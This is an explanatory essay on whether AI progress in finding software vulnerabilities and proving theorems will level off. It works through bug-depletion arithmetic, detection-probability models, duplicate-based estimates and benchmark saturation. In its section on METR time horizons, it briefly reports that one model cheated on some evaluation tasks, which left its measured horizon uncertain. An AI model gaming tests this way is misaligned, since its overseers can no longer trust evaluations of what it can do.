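# Will AI gains in finding software vulnerabilities and proving theorems level off once the easy cases are gone?

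## The forecast and what a plateau would mean

In 2024, large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could help experts look for security flaws in software and work on mathematical proofs. By late 2026 they were finding serious flaws unaided and proving conjectures that had been open for decades. Some people who work in computer security, and some who follow AI in mathematics, expect these gains to slow because they think the models have so far taken the easy cases, which will run out. People usually call such a slowdown a "plateau", but they use the word to mean several different things.

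### Checking a find

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break its security. A classic example is the buffer overflow, in which a program sets aside memory for, say, 64 characters but copies in its input without checking the length. Longer input overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker can craft such input to make the program run the attacker's instructions.

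Suspecting such a flaw takes little effort, and confirming it takes more. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) describe the usual process in *SoK*. The finder produces a proof of vulnerability, an input or procedure that triggers the flaw, and reports it to the people who maintain the software. These maintainers judge the report, write a fix and release it. A disclosed vulnerability usually also gets a CVE record, an entry in a public catalogue.

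A computer can check whether a piece of code triggers a vulnerability. CyberGym tests AI models on 1,507 past vulnerabilities. For each one, the model receives a description and has to write code that crashes the program. An attempt counts only if the same code does not crash the repaired version, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, does the checking. A mathematician or a model first translates the theorem into Lean's formal language, which is called formalisation. The proof is written in the same language, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. Lean rejects the proof if any step fails. Some results barely need a proof assistant. An AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in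 algebra, and checking it was quick, as Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) points out. The hard part was finding it among a huge number of possibilities.

A quick automatic check makes an unreliable model useful, because the model can try a thousand times and nobody has to read the failed attempts. But people still have to judge what a successful result means. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what the mathematician intended. Similarly, a crash shows that a bug exists, but people decide whether the bug endangers anyone. For example, in November 2026 a scanning service run by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sent reports of 45 vulnerabilities to curl, a code library that much software uses for internet transfers. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, writes in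 *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as no bug at all, and one as plain wrong. They had also recently raised their bar for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

### Capability, yield and remaining stock

Three quantities can level off, and they need not do so together.

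Capability is how hard a task the best available system can do. The system includes the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, steps and repeated attempts, so capability can rise without a new generation of models. WeLiveSecurity (2026), a security company's blog, reported an example from the Black Hat conference. A team at Arizona State University used older GPT models to find around 300 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Better workflows raised the count to around 600, and further training on the properties of known vulnerabilities raised it to about 1,000.

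Yield is the number of new results per month or per dollar. Remaining stock is what still waits for someone to find it. For software the bookkeeping is simple:

stock next month = stock this month + new flaws − flaws found

Depletion means that the last term exceeds the one before it, so that the stock shrinks.

An invented example shows how yield can fall while capability rises. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, of which 80 are easy, 15 medium and 5 hard. Each model has a detection probability for each kind, the chance that one attempt finds a given flaw. The first model's chances are 90% for an easy flaw, 20% for a medium one and nil for a hard one. A year later a better model scans what is left, with chances of 100%, 75% and 20%. Nobody has added any flaws in between. On average the two scans go like this:

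| Kind of flaw | At the start | First model finds | Second model finds | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 72 | 8 | 0 |
| Medium | 15 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Hard | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 18 | 7 |

The first model finds 75 flaws and the second finds only 18, although the second is better at finding every kind of flaw. If the second model had gone first, it would have found about 92. Someone who saw only the two totals might well conclude that AI had stopped improving.

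It is just as easy to mistake the effect of more spending for an improvement in AI. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview, and the number of serious vulnerabilities they disclosed rose sharply. Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage to the effort. Epoch AI therefore warned that the increase might partly reflect spending, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid to run them.

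The number of vulnerabilities a search finds is also a poor guide to how many remain. Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability, of low severity, in curl, which many people and tools had already searched. A reader in June could have concluded that curl had few left, but the release that Stenberg (2026) announced for October in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* fixed 22, one of them of high severity, compared with nine in the release before.

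Nobody can observe the stock directly. Aas (2026) treats it as a finite number X that drops to X−1 with each fix, and adds that a project which reached zero probably couldn't know it had. An engineer can extrapolate from how long past flaws went unnoticed, but a new tool can upset the estimate overnight. Gaynor, in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, recalls this happening with fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to software and watch for crashes. Once they got good enough, almost any code that parses a file format yielded a fair number of vulnerabilities. (Gaynor works for Anthropic, which sells the newest such tool.)

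The idea of a stock applies more loosely to mathematics, because there is no end to the theorems one could prove. But a given system can still run short of open problems that it can solve and that mathematicians care about.

As of December 2026, AI capability is still rising in both fields. CVE records more than doubled in 2026, and AI has settled famous open problems, including the Jacobian conjecture. No one knows how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered, though Lbath and colleagues saw no sign that they were running out in the code whose flaws they could date. None of this refutes the forecast, which is about what happens next.

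### The forecast as an argument

Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* gives the clearest version of the forecast for security. Chauvin, who co-wrote the Epoch AI analysis, offers a best guess that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70 to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model will ever find as many latent vulnerabilities (flaws already in released software). This is nearly arithmetic for the reviewed code, because if 20 to 30% remain and Mythos Preview itself found a larger share, even a perfect successor could not match it there. The inference is much shakier for code that nobody has yet scanned.

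Others expect something similar. In September, the day before Microsoft was due to fix a record 972 or so vulnerabilities at once, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) predicted that the number of vulnerabilities would keep rising as AI improves, then fall as AI runs out of them. Aas guessed that projects with the means and the motivation might remove as much as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. These forecasts are about how many vulnerabilities are found and how many remain. None of them requires AI capability to stall, and Schneier's assumes that it improves while the number is rising.

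The counterpart in mathematics is about AI's capability. In the August essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and a co-author called AI's results up to then "relatively low-hanging fruit" because none had required an extensive new theory.

Put together, the forecast that gains will flatten once the easy cases are gone needs four premises:

1. Cases differ widely in difficulty.
2. The easy ones go first.
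3. Capability will not rise fast enough to reach the harder ones.
4. New easy cases will not arrive fast enough to replace the old ones.

If all four premises hold, yield falls. They cannot show that capability levels off, because the third premise is itself the assumption that capability grows too slowly. A drop in yield would not establish that premise either, as the invented example shows.

**Cases differ widely in difficulty.** Chauvin thinks most severe vulnerabilities are easy to spot for anyone who is looking for them and reading the right code. The main exceptions Chauvin lists are programs that keep using memory they have released, errors that depend on the timing of events, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. This mix of many shallow flaws and a few deep ones fits the forecast. An even spread of difficulty would count against it, because each better model would then find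 a new batch of flaws about as large as the last. Evidence for an even spread would be a new model finding as many flaws in thoroughly scanned code as its predecessor did.

**The easy cases go first.** Schneier presumes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that AI will clear up the obvious flaws and leave subtle ones. The mathematician Terence Tao similarly calls current models "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But searchers find easy cases only where they look. Chauvin says nobody had ever searched most of the code that Mythos Preview reviewed, and Aas expects the vast majority of projects without the money or the will for a full AI audit to stay extremely vulnerable. Such code may still contain many easy flaws.

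Mathematical problems can also stay open because nobody with the right expertise has tried them. In May 2026 an OpenAI model used ideas from algebraic number theory to disprove the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry. According to the essay on Schneier on Security, an expert in algebraic number theory would probably have found a counterexample if they had looked for one, but no such expert had a reason to. If late finds continue to be as easy as early ones, the premise that easy cases will run out is wrong, or at least the plateau is further off than the forecast suggests.

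**Capability will not rise fast enough.** The maths record counts against this premise more than any of the others. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt rated the open problems AI had helped to solve by then at about the level of a low- or mid-tier question at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By August, the problems AI had helped to solve included the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures. That month, Schneier and his co-author expected AI to manage the missing kind of creativity "sooner rather than later", so they were not forecasting a lasting ceiling.

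The premise would be weakened if a newer system solved cases that older ones failed at no matter how many tries they had, at a price someone will pay. A larger number of finds is not enough, because spending more on an old model can also produce that. Several generations of models failing on the same hard cases would support the premise.

**New easy cases may replace the old ones.** Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, notes that both new features and bug fixes introduce bugs, and Schneier wrote in April that software written by AI was generally full of vulnerabilities. If developers add flaws as fast as the tools find them, the supply will not run out. The rate of discovery might still fall from its peak, but it would settle near the rate at which developers add flaws that the tools can find, even if the tools were nearly perfect.

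Stenberg also suggests a way to tell whether the old flaws are running out. If they are, tools should increasingly find only recently introduced flaws, so the age of newly reported vulnerabilities should plummet and the number of bug fixes should drop. In April neither had started to fall at curl. One project is thin evidence, as Stenberg says, but the test would work for any project that records when each flaw entered the code.

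The inflow of new vulnerabilities may shrink because developers can run the same AI tools before they release software and can rule out whole classes of flaw at once. Gaynor describes an old codebase in which every database query let an attacker insert commands. The team moved all the queries to one safe function and banned any other way of making them. That removed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two and prevented new ones of that kind.

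Mathematics has no equivalent of a codebase with no bugs left, because mathematicians can always pose more questions, and many will be easy. Taken literally, the premise that the easy cases will run out therefore looks false for mathematics. It is plausible only for problems whose solutions mathematicians would count as a real gain, and how fast such problems appear is much harder to measure than the age of a bug.

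## How repeated search uses up the easy finds

A tool that searches the same code repeatedly tends to find the easy bugs first, because each attempt has a good chance of hitting them. How quickly new finds drop off after that depends on how much the remaining bugs vary in how hard they are to find. A short formula shows why some searches stop finding bugs almost at once while others keep finding a few for years.

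### The chance of finding each bug

Let p be a bug's detection probability for a given system. One attempt misses the bug with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. Adding up these chances over all the bugs gives:

expected finds after n attempts = sum over all bugs of [1 − (1 − p)^n]

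Böhme and Falk (2020) use this sum for fuzzers in *Fuzzing*, counting each input as one attempt. An attempt could equally be one scan of the code by a language model, or one try at each problem on a list of open problems in mathematics.

The nth attempt adds a new bug only if it finds one that all the earlier attempts missed. On average, it adds the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1) over all the bugs, where p is the chance that a single attempt finds a given bug. This sum shrinks as n grows, as long as the code and the values of p stay the same.

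How fast the yield falls depends on the values of p. If 1,000 bugs all have p = 0.01, the first attempt finds 10 on average, and the yield then falls exponentially, halving every 69 attempts. A hundred attempts find about 634 of the bugs, and a thousand find nearly all of them.

Suppose instead that 100 of the bugs have p = 0.1, 300 have p = 0.001 and 600 have p = 0.00001. The expected finds are then:

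| Attempts | p = 0.1 (100 bugs) | p = 0.001 (300 bugs) | p = 0.00001 (600 bugs) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 68.2 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 28.6 | 0.6 | 129.2 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 189.7 | 6.0 | 295.7 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 300.0 | 57.1 | 457.1 |
| 100,000 | 100.0 | 300.0 | 379.3 | 779.3 |

A hundred attempts find about 129 bugs, and a thousand find about 296. The yield drops from 1.3 new bugs per attempt over the first hundred to less than 0.2 over the next nine hundred, although 70% of the bugs remain unfound after the thousandth. Later attempts still find more, with another 322 bugs found between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts.

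Suppose a better model raises the two smaller p's tenfold, to 0.01 and 0.0001. A hundred attempts with this model find about 296 bugs, as many as a thousand attempts with the old one. When p is small, the chance of finding a bug depends almost entirely on n × p, so a tenfold gain in skill has the same effect as ten times as many attempts. That is why Epoch AI could not tell from the number of finds alone whether Mythos Preview was better or its users had spent more.

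Extra attempts don't help when p is zero, as it is when a system cannot recognise a certain kind of bug. If a new ability raises p from zero to 0.01, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of finding the bug. Such bugs may be in large C programs, where models did worst in *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of whether cheaper models can rediscover flaws that AI has already found. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that these flaws depend on conditions that build up over many steps of the program, so the evidence often lies outside the code the model is looking at.

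In practice, a very small probability of finding something is as bad as zero. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) model AI discovery in general in *NOVA* and prove that a system never finds anything to which it assigns zero probability, unless something widens its range. They add that a neural network may assign almost every output some tiny probability, so finding an output depends on whether it is likely enough to turn up within the computing budget.

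### How much the chances vary

Repeated scans by language models suggest that p varies a great deal. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran the same AI scan ten times on one version of Pillow, a Python image library. Each run reported between 125 and 147 suspicious places in the code. Together the runs reported 243 different places, 56 of which appeared in all ten. If every place had had the same chance of being reported in each run, a little over one half, at most one or two would have appeared every time. On average, three runs found 76% of the 243 places and five found 86%, so the last five runs added only the remaining 14%. Not all of these places were real vulnerabilities, and the paper warns that repeating a scan cannot make up for not knowing what to look for.

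Human searchers also leave a long tail of bugs. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 open-source projects at the start of 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. A heavy-tailed curve fitted the timing of the fixes better than an exponential one. From the fitted curves, they estimate that maintainers will have fixed 5,200 to 5,900 bugs from the early-2025 code after five years, and 7,200 to 9,400 after ten.

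### Why failures fade as 1/t

Engineers knew about this tail long before language models. The chance that a single bug survives t random tests falls exponentially with t. But Adams, an IBM researcher, studied the bug history of the company's mainframe operating systems and found that the failure rate of the whole system fell much more slowly, roughly as 1/t. In 1999 Brady, Anderson and Ball showed how the exponential curves of many bugs can add up to 1/t (*Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability*).

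Let p be the share of tests that trigger a given bug. For small p, the bug survives t tests with probability of about e^(−pt), so on average it contributes p × e^(−pt) to the failure rate that remains. Now suppose the bugs are spread evenly across scales, with as many that show up once in 100 to 1,000 tests as once in 1,000 to 10,000. The density of bugs around any value of p is then k/p, for some constant k, and the total is:

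failure rate after t tests = ∫ p × (k/p) × e^(−pt) dp ≈ k/t

The two p's cancel, and the integral of what remains is about k/t. Bugs with p far above 1/t are already gone, and those with p far below it rarely cause a failure. Most failures therefore come from bugs with p near 1/t, a value that falls as testing continues. To halve the failure rate, testers have to double the total number of tests. The number of bugs found grows as k × log t, so each tenfold increase in testing finds about as many new bugs as the last.

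Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, had reached a related result in 1996 without assuming any particular spread. Since p × e^(−pt) is largest when p = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718, the failure rate from N bugs can never exceed a ceiling of N/(et). If all the bugs have the same p, the failure rate reaches the ceiling once and then falls quickly below it. If they are spread evenly across scales, the rate stays below the ceiling but, like the ceiling, falls as 1/t.

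They checked the theory against several sets of failure records, including those of the Tropico-R telephone switch. A refined version of the bound, which also used the initial failure rate, was accurate to within a factor of three as it fell from about one failure a day to about one a year. Failures sometimes became more frequent, apparently when the operator installed switches at new sites, where people used the software differently.

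That exception matters for AI because the 1/t law assumes that the search method stays the same. Brady and colleagues note from their own experience that a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, but that the next tester often finds important bugs quite quickly. Language models are a new kind of tester. Paina and colleagues compared the bugs AI agents found with those maintainers fixed. Even among bugs of the same type, two runs of one model (GPT-5.6 Luna) typically overlapped about six times as much with each other as with the maintainers' fixes. Evidently, a bug that is hard for people can be easy for a model, and vice versa. So part of the surge in AI finds may come from models searching old code for the first time, and that part should fade.

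### The cost of the next find

Böhme and Falk measured how quickly the computing effort per new find rises for fuzzers. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. One set of 25 programs each contained a known vulnerability, so they could count vulnerabilities directly. For the others, they counted crashes or measured how much of the code the fuzzer had reached.

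They estimated the effect of adding machines by recording when each find happened and dividing the times, rather than by running the fuzzers on larger and larger groups of machines. This assumes that twice as many machines generate twice as many inputs. It leaves out the work of coordinating the machines, so the actual computing needed would be higher.

Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities, so finding linearly more vulnerabilities in a given time takes exponentially more machines. But finding the same vulnerabilities in half the time takes only twice as many machines. The first result is the log t curve again, with machines in place of time, and it holds only if the p's vary widely. According to the paper, it fails if all bugs are equally likely to be found or if only one is left.

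The result for vulnerabilities comes from a small sample, but other measurements show a similar pattern. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code reached also grew roughly with the logarithm of time. The growth is not always smooth, though. When Böhme and Falk fuzzed libxml2, a library that reads XML files, coverage suddenly jumped after a long slow stretch. They ran the fuzzer for three months and found two separate phases of growth.

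Search effort need not rise exponentially for every searcher. Avestimehr and colleagues assume a different distribution, in which the chance of finding the jth easiest result is proportional to 1/j^α, with α above 1. The number of attempts needed to find D results then grows as D^α. With α = 2, finding twice as many results takes four times as many attempts, which is steep but much milder than doubling the attempts for every few extra finds.

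Practitioners replied to Böhme and Falk's paper that people can switch fuzzers. One practitioner, Cornelius Aschermann, pointed out that better ways of generating inputs can cut the effort needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. Such methods raise p in the formula, while extra machines only raise n.

An AI agent can even raise its own p's as it works. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had agents search 12 Windows components for bugs without source code or hints about where to look. Over the last million tokens (chunks of text a model writes) of its budget, Grok 4.7 kept sending reports but found only one new bug. GPT-6 Sol found 43 in its last million, up from 22 in the million before. With fixed p's, the yield should have fallen, so Sol probably got better at finding bugs as it became familiar with the code.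 Grok's results alone might have suggested that few bugs were left.

### Estimating the chance that the next find is new

In real code nobody knows the p's. But a searcher who keeps track of duplicates can still estimate how close the search is to running dry. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing:

chance that the next report is new ≈ bugs reported exactly once ÷ total number of reports

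This Good–Turing estimate follows from the formula for new finds and doesn't require knowing the individual p's. The expected number of bugs that exactly one of n attempts finds is n times the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1), because any of the n attempts could be the one that finds the bug. Dividing by n gives the average number of new bugs that the nth attempt adds, and dividing that by the average number of reports per attempt gives the share of reports that are new.

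For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), Snyk had several AI models scan the same code five times each. The company sells a static analyser, a program that looks for errors in source code without running it. The models reported 161 issues that Snyk's analyser had not. Of these, 80 turned up in only one run, 24 in two, 23 in three, 12 in four and 22 in all five, which makes 355 reports counting repeats. The chance that the next such report would be new was therefore about 80/355, or 23%. The models also reported 158 issues that the analyser had reported, and 134 of them turned up in every run. For these, the chance of something new was below 4%. The 23% probably includes many false alarms, since a model that makes a random mistake is unlikely to make the same one twice.

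In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing by treating bugs like the species an ecologist samples. Over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs, the estimate became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) show that the estimate is slightly too high on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs, it averaged 8.1% after 50 reports, while the true figure was 7.7%.

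The estimate requires a record of every report, including duplicates. The CVE catalogue is unsuitable because it has one entry per vulnerability, however many people found it. The estimate also applies only to the searcher that produced the reports. It may be near zero for one model even when a better model, or a different kind of tool, would find many more vulnerabilities.

### When new bugs keep arriving

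All of this assumes that nobody changes the code. When developers keep adding bugs, the stock changes at this rate:

dS/dt = b − hS

Here S is the stock of unfound bugs, b is the number of bugs that developers add each month, and h is the share of the stock that searchers find each month. The monthly yield is hS. The stock stops changing when hS = b, so it settles at b/h. Better tools raise h, which shrinks the stock but leaves the long-run yield at b.

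Suppose developers add 10 bugs a month and the stock is steady at 1,200. Searchers then find 10 a month, so h is 1/120. Now a new tool raises h tenfold, to 1/12, and stays at that level:

| Time since the new tool | Finds per month | Stock | Share of finds older than the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 100 | 1,200 | 100% |
| 1 year | 43 | 517 | 85% |
| 2 years | 22 | 266 | 61% |
| 5 years | 11 | 127 | 6% |
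| Long run | 10 | 120 | 0% |

The yield falls by more than three quarters in two years, although the tool is as good as ever, because it has already found so many of the bugs. Eventually searchers find 10 bugs a month, as they did before, but the software has only a tenth as many undiscovered bugs.

The yield can also fall because people search less. If they lost interest after a year and h went back to its old level, finds would drop at once from 43 a month to about 4, and the stock would start to grow again.

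Further improvements would cause new spikes in finds. If another tool raised h tenfold again after two years, finds would jump from 22 a month to about 222 and then fall faster than before. If developers began to add 20 bugs a month, perhaps because AI was writing more of their code, finds would settle at 20 a month.

The model treats all bugs as equally easy to find. If their difficulty varied realistically, the first drop would be steeper and the tail longer. Brady and colleagues combine a long tail with an inflow of new defects in a model of living species, where mutation keeps adding defects and selection removes them. The rate at which defects do harm then falls as k/t towards a floor set by the mutation rate.

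### Signs of depletion

If searchers are using up the supply of existing bugs, more of the bugs they find should be newly introduced, different searchers should report the same bugs more often, and each new bug should take more effort to find.

Stenberg's test, the age of the bugs found, responds slowly to better searching. In the example, the average bug is ten years old when found with the old tool and will be one year old in the long run with the new one. But after a year of much better searching, 85% of the bugs found still predate the new tool. So Stenberg had little reason to expect much change at curl by April. For the same reason, the increase in reports of very old bugs that Lbath and colleagues found in 2026 does not rule out that the stock of bugs is shrinking. The average age may rise for a while if a new ability exposes old bugs that no earlier tool could find.

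Duplicates can show up sooner, and they also help estimate how many bugs there are. If one team finds 100 bugs, a second team finds 80, and 20 are on both lists, then the first team found a quarter of the second team's bugs. If it also found a quarter of all the bugs, there are about 400. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. The method assumes that the two teams search independently. Two teams that use the same model will tend to find the same bugs, so they will have many duplicates and underestimate the total. Duplicates between very different searchers are better evidence. These used to be uncommon. By one estimate that Lbath and colleagues cite, others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held unknown vulnerabilities each year.

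Cost is harder to interpret, because it rises with the depth of a search even when nobody has searched the code before. When Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna, a thousand findings cost about $4 at the lowest effort setting and about $20 at the highest. A fair comparison of costs therefore needs searches of the same depth.

Checking also takes more work as new bugs become rarer. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one bad candidate in 1,000. When one candidate in 100 is a new, real bug, about 9% of the accepted reports are false. When only one in 10,000 is real, there are ten false reports for every true one. Avestimehr and colleagues call this a "contamination trap". Mathematicians who use a proof assistant largely avoid this problem, because the software almost never accepts a false proof.

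A rise in cost could also be due to changes in the models or their prices. To rule this out, researchers can rerun an old model every few months on the current version of the same software, with the same number of attempts. The model's skill does not change, so if it finds fewer and fewer new bugs, the bugs it can find are running out, though a newer model may still find others.

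## Why test scores flatten, and what early data can tell

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. As models solve more of them, few unsolved ones remain and the score flattens near its maximum, even if the models keep improving at a constant rate. Researchers call this saturation, and it makes a flat score weak evidence that capability has levelled off. Some newer measures have no maximum, but they have other weaknesses.

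### The logistic curve

A simple formula relates a model's score to its ability and the test's difficulty, both measured on the same scale:

score = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Suppose that models start three units below the difficulty and gain one unit every six months:

| Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|
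| −3 | 4.7% | |
| −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 points |
| −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| +1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| +2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
| +3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points |
| +4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points |

The scores follow an S-curve even though ability rises in a straight line. Each added unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer (the share right divided by the share wrong) by e, or about 2.7. Raising a score from 95% to 98% therefore takes about as much added ability as raising it from 5% to 12%.

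*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which describes how steeply scores rise as models improve. If all the questions are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and models go quickly from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them. If difficulty varies widely, scores rise more gradually and the test stays useful for longer. The spread of difficulty matters here for the same reason it matters in a search for bugs.

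A score can also stay below 100% because the test has mistakes. If 6% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that gets every question right scores only 94%. Unsolvable questions, such as those missing a necessary file, also lower the highest possible score. Such faults may be common. In October 2026, Epoch AI reviewed a batch of benchmarks and graded one as verified and three as flawed, but lacked the information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

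A few very hard questions can also produce a flat stretch. Suppose 90 questions have difficulty 0 and ten have difficulty 8. As ability rises from 4 to 6, the score rises only from 89% to 91%, but at ability 8 it reaches 95%. The score alone isn't enough to distinguish this pause from a permanent ceiling. Someone would have to read the failed questions and check whether they have correct answers.

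### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tries to avoid the ceiling on test scores by measuring how long a task a model can complete. A model's time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. The researchers timed experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same ones. They then fitted a logistic curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of human time, and found the task length at which that chance is 50%.

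A time horizon has no maximum, but METR can measure one well only if some of its tasks are too hard for the best models. The set METR introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and only five take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Once a model passes nearly all the tasks, its horizon is longer than most of them, leaving few tasks long enough to measure it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

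The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, are even less certain because the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

A steady doubling of the time horizon also need not mean steady progress, because doubling the time a task takes people does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

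In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

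### Joining many tests together

Combining easy and hard tests on one scale is another way around the ceiling. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. No single test can compare a very old model with a very new one, because the old model fails everything on a hard test and the new one passes everything on an easy test. But models in between have scores on both, which show how much harder one test is than the other.

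The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method. Its scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer), the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which was five points above the previous best and higher than expected from that trend, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

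When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months. Cotra gives a slower long-run pace of a little less than two doublings a year from 2019 through 2025, but most of that period came before reasoning models. Both measures rely heavily on coding and other tasks whose answers a computer can check.

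A single index can hide large differences between subjects. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) puts the model at 170 in maths and 164 in software engineering, a gap worth about five months of progress on the overall trend. Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, which inflates its score. And a high score does not guarantee that a model can do useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

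Saturation causes trouble even here, because no finite ability gives a score of exactly 100% in the logistic formula. A statistician may therefore have to replace a perfect score with something slightly lower. Using 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the difficulty, while using 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index has depended on this choice since Epoch AI revised its method in November.

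Still, a slowdown on the index or in time horizons would be much better evidence of a plateau in capability than a flat score on one test. Neither had slowed by November 2026. Epoch AI cautions that the faster progress since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check. That caution applies less to finding vulnerabilities and proving theorems, because a computer can check most of the results.

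### Why nobody can date the turning point in advance

It is tempting to fit an S-curve to the progress so far and read off when it will bend. But the early part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential curve, which never bends. Suppose some measure of capability starts at about 1 and at first doubles every four months, but can never exceed a ceiling K. After n four-month periods, its value is:

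value = 2^n/(1 + 2^n/K)

While 2^n is much smaller than K, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1, so the ceiling has almost no effect on the data:

| Months | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 15.7 |
| 24 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 32 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 48 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |

After two years, the highest and lowest curves differ by only 6%. No measurement of time horizons is nearly that precise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top of the interval was more than 12 times the bottom. Yet two years after that, the curve with the lower ceiling has reached four-fifths of its ceiling and is flattening, while the curve with no ceiling is five times as high.

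The turning point, where growth in absolute terms is fastest, comes when the value reaches half the ceiling. That takes about 40 months with the lower ceiling and 53 with the higher one, so raising the ceiling tenfold delays it by only 13 months. Even a rough estimate of the ceiling would be enough to predict the turning point quite well, as long as the early growth rate held. But nobody knows the ceiling on AI capability to within a factor of ten, or whether there is one near current levels.

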